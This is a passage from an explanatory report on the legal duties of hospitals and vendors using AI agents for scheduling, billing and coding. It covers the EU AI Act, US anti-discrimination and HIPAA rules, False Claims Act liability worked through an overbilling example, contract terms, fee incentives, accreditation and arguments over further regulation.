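The Commission's guidelines are still a draft, presented on May 19, 2026, and will not be binding even in their final form, according to SRD Rechtsanwälte's *High-Risk AI under the EU AI Act*. Only the EU's Court of Justice can give a binding interpretation of the Act.

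The duties were due to apply to Annex III systems from August 2026, but the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) moved the date to December 2, 2027. For AI in regulated products such as medical devices, the new date is August 2, 2028. A system already on the market by the relevant date is exempt until its design changes significantly, though systems intended for public authorities must comply by August 2, 2030 regardless. A private hospital could use an older agent for years without these duties applying. Hospitals and vendors will probably disagree about whether replacing the language model inside an agent is a significant change.

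### Discrimination law still covers booking and billing

In the United States, a scheduling tool that falls outside 92.210 is still subject to section 1557's general ban on discrimination. DLA Piper notes that the ban covers any provider that receives Medicare payments, which includes nearly every hospital. A hospital that buys the software from a vendor keeps this duty, because HHS (2024) holds covered organizations responsible for their subcontractors' compliance.

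Cases are harder when the software never uses race. HHS describes "proxy discrimination" as treating people differently based on a criterion that looks neutral but is so closely tied to a group that it amounts to using group membership itself. HHS discusses this mainly for insurance benefits, but calls it one of the theories its investigators can use for any section 1557 complaint.

A clinic might use past missed visits and zip code to choose which patients to double-book, and Black patients might wait longer as a result. The clinic would argue that both variables predict missed visits and that empty slots harm other patients. A patient's lawyer would answer that zip code stands in for race and that researchers have shown how to remove most of the gap with little downside. The clinic would have a much stronger defense if it had measured the waits and changed the scheduling objective than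 if it had never checked. HHS decides such complaints case by case, so a clinic can't know in advance how closely a variable can track race before HHS objects.

Poor service for patients who speak little English can count as discrimination based on national origin. A hospital that offers 24-hour booking in English but only a voicemail box in Vietnamese is likely to face a complaint.

### Privacy duties of the hospital and the vendor

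Under HIPAA, the federal health privacy law, a vendor that handles patients' records for a hospital is a "business associate". The two must sign a contract that limits what the vendor may do with the records, and regulators can penalize the vendor directly for some violations. If the vendor sends records to another company's language model, that company generally needs such a contract too. The hospital should ask the vendor to list every company that handles the records, since it may know of only the vendor itself.

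The contract should also state whether the vendor may use the records to improve its product. Learning from one hospital's denied claims can benefit the vendor and its other customers, and the hospital has to decide whether the law and its own policies allow this use.

When an agent faxes a chart to the wrong number or tells a stranger about a patient's visit, the hospital has to assess whether it must notify the patient. A vendor that discovers a breach must tell the hospital without unreasonable delay and within 60 days, and the hospital then has up to 60 days to tell patients. Because an agent can repeat the same fault on every call, hospitals should negotiate a limit of a day or two for the vendor's notice.

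HIPAA's Security Rule requires hospitals and vendors to assess risks, control access and record activity in systems that hold patient data. It also requires a unique identity for each user, so a hospital would have trouble justifying an agent that works under a clerk's login. In January 2025 HHS proposed a much stricter version. McDermott's *Final action on HIPAA Security Rule modifications now projected for July 2027* (2026) reports that HHS has moved the projected date for a final decision from May 2026 to July 2027. Clark Hill's *HHS Moves HIPAA Security Rule Overhaul to Long-Term Agenda* (2026) notes that such dates are planning estimates. The existing rule applies in the meantime.

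### What a hospital "knows" when software chose the code

The False Claims Act punishes anyone who knowingly submits a false claim to a federal program or causes someone else to submit one. The statute defines "knowingly" as having actual knowledge that the claim is false, or acting in deliberate ignorance or reckless disregard of whether it is. The government doesn't have to prove an intent to defraud, but honest mistakes and ordinary carelessness are not enough for liability. In a 2023 case against the SuperValu pharmacy chain, the Supreme Court held that knowledge depends on what the defendant actually believed at the time, so a hospital can't rely on a favorable reading of the rules that its lawyers find later.

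With a touchless claim, perhaps nobody at the hospital has seen the billing code, so the argument shifts to what people knew about the agent. Imagine three hospitals using the same faulty software. The first audits 300 claims a month and stops the agent within days of finding a pattern, so it has a strong defense. At the second, a coder warned her manager in February that the agent was billing too many visits at the top level, and the manager did nothing because revenue was up. That hospital has hardly any defense. The third has never audited the agent. It would argue that it trusted a reputable vendor, while the government would call it reckless to send thousands of claims to Medicare without checking one.

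Some managers may decide it is safer not to audit, because an audit would give them knowledge of errors. The words "deliberate ignorance" are meant to keep that strategy from working. Auditing also lets a hospital find errors while the resulting overpayments are still few enough to repay without much trouble.

If last month's audit found that 2 percent of claims were wrong, the hospital knows that some of this month's claims will be wrong too, but not which ones. Human coders also make mistakes, and running a careful process with a low error rate is not usually fraud. But if the hospital learns why errors happen, for example that the agent always overcodes visits with a cancelled test, and still lets the agent code those visits, each new claim of that kind is much harder to call an honest mistake.

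### Six months of overbilling, worked through

Suppose a vendor updates its coding agent on January 1. By June 30, the new version has coded 20,000 Medicare emergency visits for one hospital without human review. On July 10, the hospital finishes an audit of 300 of these claims. Twelve are coded one visit level too high, adding $60 per claim on average, and none are coded too low. All twelve errors occurred because the new version counts tests that the doctor ordered and then cancelled.

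Twelve errors in 300 is 4 percent, which suggests about 800 wrong claims and $48,000 in overpayments. The true total could be from about $25,000 to $83,000. The hospital must repay the money whether or not anyone was at fault. Under federal law, it has 60 days from identifying an overpayment to report and return it. Since January 2025, Medicare's rules have paused that deadline for up to 180 days while a hospital investigates in good faith whether the same cause produced other overpayments.

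| Date | Who | What they should do |
| --- | --- | --- |
| July 10 | Hospital | Stop the agent from sending emergency claims, preserve its logs, notify the vendor and bring in a lawyer |
| Within days | Vendor | Supply the version history and a list of visits with cancelled tests, and warn other customers that run this version |
| September 8 | Hospital | Repay by this date if it isn't investigating further |
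| January 6 | Hospital | The pause ends by this date, even if the investigation isn't finished |
| Early March | Hospital | Repay by this date at the very latest |

The hospital shouldn't plan to use all that time. Because the cause is known, if the logs are good, it can search all 20,000 visits for cancelled tests in a few days instead of estimating the total from a sample. It should also check whether an earlier version of the agent had the same fault, because the duty to repay covers the past six years. Medicare patients usually pay about a fifth of the price of such visits, so some of the $60 belongs to them. The agent probably overbilled private insurers as well, and the hospital must correct those claims as its contracts with the insurers require.

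Knowingly keeping an overpayment past the repayment deadline can itself violate the False Claims Act. A violator owes three times the government's loss plus a penalty for each false claim, currently at least about $14,000. For 800 false claims that cost the government $48,000 in total, triple damages are $144,000, but the penalties start at about $11 million. Hospitals often pay much less after a settlement or court ruling, but the potential liability is still too large to treat a $48,000 problem as a minor bookkeeping matter.

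*The hospital* will say that it tested the agent before launch, that the vendor changed it without notice, that its own audit found the fault and that it made a prompt refund. If it finds signs that an employee knew earlier, it should consider telling the government at once, because a court can award double instead of triple damages against a defendant that reports a violation within 30 days and cooperates fully.

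The government will ask why the audit came only after six months. It will also ask whether the share of high-level visits jumped in January, who received the report on that share, and what they did about it. A former billing coder may already have given it the answers, since the act lets private individuals sue on the government's behalf and keep part of the money recovered.

The vendor will probably cite a clause that makes the hospital responsible for every claim it submits, and may add that the hospital chose the confidence threshold and could have reviewed more visits. These are reasonable arguments about which of the two should bear the cost, but they don't protect the vendor from the government if its engineers knew about the cancelled tests in March and kept the version running, because the act also covers those who cause false claims.

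On these facts, the hospital would most likely repay the money without facing a fraud case, provided nobody ignored a warning. The vendor's legal position depends more on what it knew about problems at its other customers. If three of them had reported the same fault by April, the vendor had more evidence of the problem than any one hospital did.

### Contract terms that make supervision possible

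To test new versions of an agent and trace its errors, a hospital needs notice of updates and logs it can read. It has to secure both in the contract before it signs, while the vendor still wants the sale.

| Term | What to ask for | Effect in the overbilling case |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Notice of updates | Thirty days' warning of changes to the model, instructions or thresholds, and the right to keep the old version while testing | The hospital could have replayed emergency visits in December |
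| Access to logs | The hospital's own copy of each action, with the version number and the evidence used | The hospital finds the affected claims in days |
| Audit rights | Permission to test the product, hire outside reviewers and share the results with regulators | The vendor can't delay the investigation by claiming secrecy |
| Liability | Payment for refund work and for penalties that the vendor's fault causes, with a cap well above a year's fees | The hospital recovers some of its costs |
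| Exit | A list of open cases in a usable format, help for 90 days and the right to leave after a failed audit | The hospital can stop the agent without losing track of its claims |

Security fixes may need to go live before the 30-day notice period ends, so the notice clause needs to exempt them and require a report afterwards. Logs should be kept for at least as long as the claims can be challenged. The minimum is six years, but some suits under the False Claims Act can be filed up to ten years after the violation.

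Liability clauses do the least to help a hospital supervise the agent, though lawyers tend to give them the most attention. A contract can't shift the hospital's duty to Medicare onto the vendor, and a startup with $5 million in the bank can't cover an $11 million penalty, whatever it has promised to pay. If a small hospital can win only two of these terms, it should choose notice of updates and access to logs. They cost the vendor little and prevent or shorten the problems that the liability clause would pay for.

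### Paying the vendor a share of collections

Suppose the vendor receives 4 percent of what the hospital collects. If its agent bills 5,000 borderline visits one level higher, adding $100 to each, the hospital collects an extra $500,000 and the vendor earns an extra $20,000. This can happen without anyone planning it, if the vendor's engineers keep the changes that raise revenue and drop those that lower it. Over several updates, the agent will then bill more visits at higher levels.

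If auditors later reject all 5,000 codes, the hospital must return $500,000 and may face penalties, while the vendor keeps its $20,000 fee unless the contract requires it to return the money. HHS's inspector general has warned since the 1990s that percentage fees can encourage billing companies to upcode. If a billing company receives the hospital's Medicare payments itself, Medicare generally doesn't allow its fee to depend on the amount billed or collected.

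Other fees also have drawbacks. A vendor paid per touchless claim gains by sending fewer visits to coders, and one paid a flat subscription has less reason to improve the product. For coding, a flat fee with deductions for errors found in the hospital's random audit seems the least harmful. The deduction would be the same for an overcharge as for an undercharge of the same size. A share of collections is easier to defend when the agent pursues unpaid claims and can't change their codes, because the agent can then raise revenue only by getting the payer to pay what the hospital has already billed.

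### Accreditation and voluntary guidance

In September 2025 the Joint Commission, which accredits most American hospitals, and the Coalition for Health AI, an industry group, published guidance on the responsible use of AI. It covers clinical tools and administrative ones such as billing and scheduling software. It recommends a governance structure, monitoring after launch, checks for bias, staff training and confidential reporting of safety events. The two bodies said detailed playbooks and a voluntary certification would follow. Hospitals do not have to follow the guidance to keep their accreditation.

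URAC, another accrediting organization, introduced an accreditation for healthcare AI in 2025, with separate tracks for companies that develop it and organizations that use it. That November, the Health Sector Coordinating Council, through which the industry works with the government on security, previewed AI security guidance that includes risks from outside suppliers. NIST offers a general framework for managing AI risks, in addition to its early project on agents' identities and permissions.

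| Outside check | Covers administrative agents? | Tests the product? | Voluntary? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Joint Commission and Coalition for Health AI | Yes | No; it describes what a hospital should have in place | Yes |
| URAC accreditation | Yes, if the organization includes them | No; it examines policies and processes | Yes, though a customer could demand it |
| Health Sector Coordinating Council | Yes, for security | No | Yes |
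| NIST's framework and agent project | Yes, in general terms | No | Yes |

Paperwork checks can help. An organization that must name a person responsible for each agent may discover that nobody is, and accreditors can notice that a busy department has no audit plan. But they would not have found the cancelled tests. A reviewer could have confirmed that the hospital had a policy of auditing claims and that the vendor had a procedure for updates, and the agent would still have overbilled 800 visits. A buyer who sees a certificate should ask whether anyone tested the current version on cases with known answers, and how many it got wrong.

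### Whether administrative agents need more regulation

Supporters of new rules can argue that Congress wrote the device exclusion for different software. In 2016, billing programs mostly stored claims and applied rules that people had written, so software classed as administrative made few decisions. An agent that chooses codes or decides which authorization requests to send can affect public money and treatment. The False Claims Act applies only after the harm, and enforcing it depends on somebody noticing. A hospital that profits from an error has little reason to look for it, and a patient who never got an authorization may not know that an agent stopped the request.

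Having each hospital do all its own testing is also wasteful. At ten minutes a claim, the 3,000-claim audit needed to rule out an error rate above one in a thousand takes 500 hours. If 200 hospitals use the same agent and each runs this audit, they would spend 100,000 hours on nearly the same work, but most would skip it. One public test of 3,000 claims, plus a local check of 300 claims at each hospital, would take about 10,500 hours in total.

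Opponents reply that existing law already punishes the outcomes that matter and leaves hospitals free to choose how to prevent them. Human coders also make mistakes, but they don't need a regulator's approval before they start work. Advance approval would also fit badly with software that has to change often. If a regulator took four months to clear each version, hospitals might have to keep using an agent with outdated codes after the yearly October revision. Large vendors can afford a compliance department more easily than small ones, so heavy rules could leave hospitals with fewer products to choose from. The EU's treatment of emergency chatbots suggests how a badly placed regulatory boundary can discourage a safety feature.

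The objections to approving every billing agent like a medical device are strong, but they are much weaker against rules that make vendors disclose what they know. Regulators could require any vendor whose agent acts without routine review to publish an error rate measured by outsiders, announce significant updates and tell all its customers when one customer finds a serious fault. These duties wouldn't delay an October update. In the overbilling case, the duty to tell all customers about a fault could have stopped the agent in April.

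Software that handles symptoms during booking needs stricter rules, because a refund can't undo the harm from a missed emergency. Regulators could require a test, with realistic callers, of how the software responds to symptoms. They could apply it to every booking agent that talks to patients, so that vendors couldn't avoid the test by leaving out the symptom check.
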